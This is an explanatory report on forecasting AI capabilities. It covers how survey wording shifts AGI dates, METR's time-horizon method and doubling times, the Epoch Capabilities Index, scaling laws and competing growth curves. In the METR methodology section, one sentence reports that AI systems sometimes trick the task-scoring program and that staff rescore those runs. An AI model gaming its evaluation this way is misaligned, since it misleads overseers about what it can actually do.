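# Forecasting Large AI Projects Under Competition, and How Far Past Progress Predicts Them

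## What is being forecast, and how to state the question

AI forecasting assigns dates and probabilities to what AI systems will be able to do. A few openly competing companies each spend tens of billions of dollars building more capable systems, and governments, investors and the companies themselves have to plan around guesses about what will arrive and when. Forecasters make those guesses by extending measured trends, polling experts, and modeling how chips, money and research effort turn into capability. All of these methods need an agreed event to date, and much of the apparent disagreement in the field comes from people forecasting different events under the same name.

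### Laboratories, training runs and straight lines

A frontier laboratory builds AI systems at or near the frontier, which is the highest capability that any system has reached at a given date. In December 2026 the three leading laboratories are Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4 Neon). In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi (2026) put Astra level with Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests.

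A laboratory makes a new system in a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months that adjusts billions of numerical settings in a neural network until it performs well. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). As a rough example, 100,000 specialized chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip draws a little over a kilowatt, including cooling, the site needs more than 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. The laboratory also needs training data, staff to design the run and the many experiments before it, and money for all of this.

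Researchers disagree about which input matters most to AI progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. But they thought halving any of the five would have slowed it substantially, and their answers varied widely.

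Testers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observed that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, after which they no longer separate a good system from a better one. An index such as the ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, held task length fixed and tracked the success rate on text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a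 half, the success rate, as judged by experienced workers, rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

Several of these quantities have grown exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d), and therefore log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

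The second equation describes a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth plots as this line on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, so a forecaster can extend it with a ruler and easily see if it bends. Sarma and colleagues report that METR estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Growth from five hours to 167 hours, one working month, would take log₂(167/5), or about 5.1, doublings. The logarithmic axis can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because a system half a doubling above the line appears close to it but has a horizon 41% longer than the line predicts.

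### How wording moved the answers in one survey

The Grace survey, taken in October 2023, is out of date as a forecast, but it is still the best demonstration of how much a question's wording can change the answer. The researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

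Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the two dates should be close together. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about occupations first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or ignored the instruction about adoption. Because the two versions differed in all these ways at once, we cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right.

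A simpler change in the question's format also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

The meaning of HLMI has varied between surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used it for machines that match or beat a typical person in most professions, a much less demanding standard, and their respondents' median date for a 50% chance of it was 2040–2050. In the 2025 survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, and the median was 2030. Sarma and colleagues, in the RAND review, mistakenly attach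 the Müller and Bostrom wording to the Grace result and describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the respondents had been told to ignore.

AI Impacts, the group behind the Grace survey, ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed the results as forthcoming. A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts from a panel polled in April and May 2026. The forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly human-level ability across most fields. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.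 The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

Those dates are conditional, which summaries tend to omit. The institute first asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the median expert answered 80%. The 2050 date assumes that this will happen, and is the year by which it is then 50% likely to have happened. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore 80% times 50%, or 40%. The experts' 75% point, 2065, becomes 60% in the same way, so the unconditional even-odds date is around 2057. These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of two separate answers need not give the median of the experts' combined forecasts. The shift from 2047 in the Grace survey to 2050 here isn't evidence of growing doubt, because the people, the definition and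 the method of judging all changed.

### What an answerable question contains

The investor Nathan Benaich closed the *State of AI Report 2026* with nine predictions for the following twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Benaich did not define AGI, as Lee (2026) complained in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so the prediction cannot be graded. A question that people can settle specifies a milestone, a reliability level, a date, a rule for unreleased systems, and a condition on which the forecast depends.

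A forecast depends mostly on which milestone is chosen. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, prefers to forecast events inside a laboratory. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when the "Automated Coder" would arrive, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned to two stronger milestones. The table compares these with two broader definitions from the RAND review.

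| Milestone | What has to be true | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | A laboratory's engineering staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | A laboratory's research output |
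| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | All white-collar work |
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Systems do most economically valuable work at or above human level | The labor market, in principle |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Economic growth figures |

Evidence about one milestone may not be evidence about another. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually think the obstacle comes after AI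 research is automated, for instance in collecting data from other fields. The objection is sound, but it does not show that this obstacle exists. Tadepalli finds the obstacle plausible but does not argue for it at length.

The question should also specify a reliability level, because the same system has a shorter time horizon at 80% success than at 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. The standard of success matters as much. Mertens and colleagues project 88–97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030, but they count work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, and many employers would not accept such work.

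A question should also name the version of the test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so a later system could score lower without being worse.

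Dates look easy, but "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and the two readings are twelve months apart.

Whether a question counts unreleased systems determines which stage of a technology the forecaster is dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Grace and colleagues used an even earlier stage in their questions on individual tasks, counting a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chose to.

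### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A forecaster can ask when a milestone will come if developers go as fast as is technically feasible, or when it will come allowing for the chance of laws, pauses and agreements. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project chose the first, conditional form. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they had been unclear about which question they were answering. Their supplementary notes implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming none. They considered a conditional date more informative than one that also depends on guesses about how much slowing will occur.

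Arithmetic supports them. For a milestone M and a slowdown S,

P(M) = P(M | no S) · P(no S) + P(M | S) · P(S).

In that update, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, assuming no slowdown. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the 60% to 20%. The reader's overall figure is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 48%. Other readers can substitute their own estimates, which they couldn't do if they were given only the 48%.

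If a slowdown happens, nobody can tell whether a conditional forecast was right. The condition also needs its own definition, but by November the group was writing "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" without defining "substantial". A slowdown is a real possibility, since in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing, which means developing more slowly than is technically possible.

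The term "all-things-considered" can mislead here. AI Futures also uses it for a forecast that corrects its model's output for factors the model omits. Halstead's 60% is such a forecast, lowered from the model's 70%, and it still assumes no slowdown.

A forecast can be conditional on AI capabilities as well as on policy. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Sarma and colleagues want more questions conditional on decisions, because an official who hears "20%" learns little about whether any action would change that probability.

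### Turning a slogan into questions

Take the claim "laboratory X will have AGI by 2028", and read the date as 31 December 2028. A forecaster could replace it with these:

1. Will METR publish, by 31 March 2029, a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for a system that X announced by the end of 2028? Unannounced systems do not count, and no condition applies.
2. Will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours for such a system, under the same rules?
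3. Will X state in a signed public document that, for one full quarter before the end of 2028, AI wrote and reviewed 99% of the changes to its software without human edits? Internal systems count.
4. Will most members of a panel chosen in advance agree, on 31 January 2029, that X was selling a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI by the end of 2028?
5. If no law, government order or agreement between laboratories stops X's largest training runs for more than 90 days before the end of 2028, will X reach the 50% horizon of 167 hours by then, on METR's figures? If one does, the question is void.

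The 99% rule is a proxy for the Automated Coder, whose definition depends on what a company would prefer, which outsiders cannot observe. The list also lets readers check whether a forecaster is consistent, since it is a mistake to rate the 80% horizon more likely than the 50% horizon. If someone who made the original claim objects that none of this is what "AGI" meant, they would have to name an observation that does count.

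A good standard question for comparing forecasting methods is when the first AI system from any developer will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours (a working year of about 2,000 hours divided by twelve). A system counts from the day it is announced, even if only selected customers can use it, but systems that a laboratory keeps to itself don't count. METR's central estimate, on the task set it is using at the time, determines whether a system has reached the threshold. The forecast initially assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

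This milestone is weaker than the Automated Coder. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one year. One year is twelve times as long as this milestone's one month, and the required success rate is stricter, so on this estimate the working-month system should come first, perhaps by a wide margin. By August Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

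## Extending a measured capability trend

To predict the date of the working-month milestone, a forecaster needs the time horizon of a recent system, the rate at which horizons have been growing, and some reason to expect that rate to continue. METR publishes the first two. Both are statistical estimates from a fairly small set of tests, so the method matters to anyone extending the trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

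METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than a day. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, describes them as professionals with about five years' experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours give four hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts at a typical task in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's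 estimate.

The AI system then attempts each task, normally six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Staff look for runs in which the system tricked the scoring program, and rescore them. METR next fits a logistic curve to that system's successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, a reflects how capable the system is, and b is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is log 1, which is zero. So log₂(t) = a/b, and the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b).

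With t in minutes, an invented system with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 66% on a one-hour task and 24% on an eight-hour task. Setting the left side to log 4, about 1.39, gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. It doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth on the chart is a finding rather than an assumption.

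The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running one task six times therefore adds much less information than running six different tasks.

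### Doubling times and the first dates

The original chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months. On the newer task set, METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The 196-day figure relies on old estimates for pre-2023 systems, which METR did not retest.

Changing the set of tasks made the measured trend steeper, although the AI systems themselves had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set and a fifth shorter on the new one. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

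Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the last system on that version of the chart. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. The table shows when each trend reaches a working month, starting from the central estimate and from both ends of the interval.

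| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 | January 2028 | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | October 2027 | June 2027 | November 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | April 2027 | February 2027 | August 2026 |

The uncertainty about Mythos shifts the date by almost a year on the 131-day trend and by 17 months on the 196-day trend, because the ends of its interval are log₂(55/8.5), or 2.7, doublings apart. Both shifts are larger than the roughly seven months between the two trends' central dates, so measuring this one system better would help as much as settling which trend is right. The dates in August and early November 2026 have already passed without METR reporting a one-month horizon.

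### Too few long tasks, and uncertain human times

The interval is wide because METR's task set has become too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed successful human attempts at only five of those. When a system passes nearly every task, the few it fails determine where its curve crosses 50%, and different results on two or three of them can move the crossing by many hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. When METR added Mythos on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it added no more systems until November.

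In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 complained that 14 prompts had dominated that year's discussion of AI, and that a lab could train for them, even by accident, because their topics were public.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

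That result is more reassuring for the working-month forecast than it looks, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the date on which METR's estimate reaches 167 hours. The system's true horizon on that date might be 73 hours, or 384. The date would move only if METR found and corrected the error, and then by 1.2 doublings, or about five months on the 131-day trend. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the slope of the trend, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Testing for it would require data that METR has not released.

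### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On a logarithmic chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve f that all the systems share:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Each system has its own ability α, while f converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for AI. Fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 systems, f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's set is hardly harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. The step from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The fitted curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all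 twelve measures tried, mostly because they gave better estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The consequence for forecasting follows from the formula. A system's 50% horizon is the t at which α = β · f(log₂ t). If ability rises steadily by g a day, the time it takes to get from horizon t₁ to horizon t₂ is

β · [f(log₂ t₂) − f(log₂ t₁)] / g

This gives a constant doubling time, β/g, only where f is a straight line with a slope of one. The strongest systems are already past the flat stretch, and for them the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely affects the starting point for Mythos. But the longest tasks in the set take about 30 hours. Nobody has measured the shape of f between 30 and 167 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it stays straight. The flatter f is in that range, the faster the last doublings will come.

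Oddly, the abilities α, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the paper's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may be a good record of growing ability, but with an axis labeled slightly misleadingly in hours.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, makes a more general objection. He argues that benchmark scores can show that one system is better than another but not how much better, because a small increase in score could reflect a huge or a trivial increase in real capability. If he is right, nobody can tell from a chart of these scores whether progress is accelerating, since a straight line on one axis is a curve on another that is just as defensible. A forecast of when METR's estimate will reach 167 hours is less affected, because it depends only on a regular trend continuing.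 However, that forecast doesn't establish what an AI will be able to do for an employer on that day.

### Work outside the test set

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's human completion times come from people who are new to the task. An employee who knows the project would often be much faster, so a one-month horizon covers less than a month of that employee's work.

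*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derived from the trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same systems. The best system on the trend in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

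The comparison is rough because Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, and some tasks that staff give an AI may be impossible for anyone. A gap of this size still fits METR's warning about different kinds of work. Naam also makes a more troubling claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Four months at one company is limited evidence, but if the pattern lasts, an AI could reach the working-month milestone while still often failing at half-hour jobs in a real office.

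### What METR measures now

METR replaced the saturated chart on 20 November 2026. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with "getting harder to measure", presents a new time-horizon analysis and METR's own capability index, the MCI. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one task, systems had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

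The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about one work week and that time horizons double roughly every 110 days.

METR's estimate of about 40 hours is now the better starting point, because the working-month milestone depends on the task set METR is using. From 40 hours, a month is log₂(167/40), or about 2.1, doublings away. Counted from the day METR published, which is later than the system's release, the milestone arrives in early July 2027 at the new doubling time, in August 2027 on the 131-day trend, and at the end of December 2027 on the 196-day trend. All three dates fall between the June 2027 and January 2028 dates that Mythos gave. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because "about a work week" is a rounded figure.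 If the unrounded estimate were 30 hours, the early July date would move to late August, and if it were 50, to early June.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who distrusts one organization's task set can use the ECI instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that the score of system m on benchmark b is

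score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The method works because the benchmarks overlap. An old system may have scores only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but systems in between have scores on some of both. A computer can then search for the set of capabilities and difficulties that best reproduces all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both with one easy benchmark. Epoch rescales the numbers for the published index.

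On the original scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To give the units some meaning, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's horizons and obtained

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. By this formula a horizon of 167 hours needs a capability of about 3.74. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 and adding 0.55 a year, the frontier gets there in summer 2027. The ends of the interval give March 2027 and January 2028.

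That is very close to the dates from METR's chart, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's own data, which then covered horizons of only a few hours. The index adds evidence that progress across many benchmarks has been roughly linear, and linear growth in C corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

The index shares some of the chart's weaknesses. It gives each system a single number, even though Claude systems did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A high score does not guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when Epoch gave six systems real tasks from its own staff, none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

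### The Mythos jump

In April 2026, progress appeared to outpace the straight-line trend. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI using internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. On this scale, Anthropic's systems had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), an essay on the episode, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the old rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

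The estimated acceleration depends on where the new line starts. If it starts at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts one system later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the start by one system more than doubles the new slope because so few systems determine it.

The essay shows how risky it is to extend such a short trend line. Its author converted the larger estimate into time horizons and got 87 hours for Mythos, above the top of the interval METR published a month later. A hypothetical doubling every month from there gave more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, whereas METR's November figure was about 40 hours. The author called that scenario unlikely, however, and thought Mythos was probably an outlier.

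The old trend would have added about 2.6 points in those two months, so a single jump would leave Anthropic about five points, or four months, ahead of that trend, and the lead would stay at four months. If growth has instead risen from 15.5 to 29 points a year, each later milestone will take a little over half as long as it would have.

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and fell on the old trend line, which suggested that Mythos was a jump above it. Mythos reportedly belonged to a new, larger class of system, and a company moves up a class only occasionally. Later evidence points toward a steeper slope as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts Anthropic's index, including unreleased systems, and shows a trend of about 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart several ways and argues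 that METR's assessment rules out a jump alone. But a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, or about 25 points a year, also fits well.

Outsiders cannot determine whether the pace of progress has doubled, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public time horizons do not show such a change, since a doubling time of 110 days is less than a fifth faster than one of 131 days. But they cover only released systems, so they would not show any acceleration that has yet to reach a released product.

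### Scaling laws, and the gap between loss and skill

The time horizon and the ECI are both measured on finished systems, but laboratories can also forecast a system's performance before they train it. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

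In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in 2022 by separating the size of the model, N, from the amount of training data, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, since no model can predict text perfectly. Such formulas proved accurate enough to plan with. For example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

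Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder, partly because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 8% of the time. At 98% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Small, smooth gains on each step therefore produce a sudden gain on the whole task, and a forecaster who tracks only completed tasks sees almost no progress until late. Real tasks are more complicated because a model can notice and fix its mistakes, and its loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of how well it does that.

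Since those early formulas, laboratories have also begun to follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, in which the system practices tasks and receives rewards for success. According to Newsroom America, this has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. A system can therefore become much better at long programming tasks without becoming much better at predicting text.

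In late 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's perplexity figures showed pretraining loss improving faster than its earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's MCI showed no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token given the correct preceding text, but to finish a long task, a system has to build on thousands of tokens that it wrote itself, including its mistakes. METR published the hypothesis in a note that went through less review than its usual reports. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who had used the old relationship to convert OpenAI's new loss figures into time horizons would have expected a time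 horizon of one working month too soon.

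## Choosing the curve and the margin of error

The dates for the working-month milestone, from July to December 2027, all come from assuming that time horizons keep growing exponentially. Curves that level off and curves that speed up fit METR's past measurements about as well. A forecaster has to pick a curve and then estimate how wrong the resulting date could be.

### Three curves that start alike

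*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how small a change turns exponential growth into the S-shaped curve called a sigmoid: subtract a quadratic term that is tiny at first. If growth instead rises more than proportionally with size, the curve is hyperbolic. For a quantity H, the three curves are:

- Exponential: dH/dt = kH
- Sigmoid: dH/dt = kH · (1 − H/H_max)
- Hyperbolic: dH/dt = kH^(1+a), with a above zero

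When H is 1% of the ceiling H_max, a sigmoid grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential. The gap widens as H rises. Past the inflection point, at half the ceiling, each month adds less than the month before.

Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 40 hours, about METR's November figure, and that horizons double every 131 days when far below any ceiling. With exponential growth, the horizon reaches 167 hours in 270 days. With sigmoid growth, it takes 352 days if the ceiling is 400 hours and 568 days if the ceiling is 200 hours, and it never gets there if the ceiling is 150 hours. But a sigmoid with a 200-hour ceiling would so far have fallen only 20% below the exponential. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) put the usual error in a time horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, so nobody could detect a 20% shortfall.

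Hyperbolic growth is just as hard to spot. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the milestone comes only two weeks early, but the curve reaches infinity in about three and a half years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) names recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, as a possible cause of such growth. METR's note gives another reason to expect an upward bend. An AI able to do everything people can would have no longest task, so its time horizon would be infinite. Nobody has much data on when the bend would start. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses that real growth would depart from the curve before the curve reaches infinity.

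In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four shapes to METR's task results and found that they described the past equally well. On average, the exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and an accelerating quadratic curve reached it in November 2027, a gap of ten months that grows to more than two and a half years at a horizon of 125 years. The saturating curve almost never reached one month. Moss does not say how many hours a month contains, so these dates aren't comparable with those for 167 hours. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial guess.

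Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested curves more strictly, by fitting eight of them to early data and scoring them on later data. On three of four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which laboratories train to work through a problem before answering. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, so the test cannot rule one out.

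### A plateau forecast in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 systems, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

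They also built a model with two sigmoids:

time horizon = γ₁ · b(date) · (1 + γ₂ · r(date))

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the extra ability from reasoning training, and the two γ constants set the scale. The r term applies only to reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The idea is that gains from larger models and more data were running out when reasoning training arrived and kept total ability rising. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for b and 6 June 2026 for r. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

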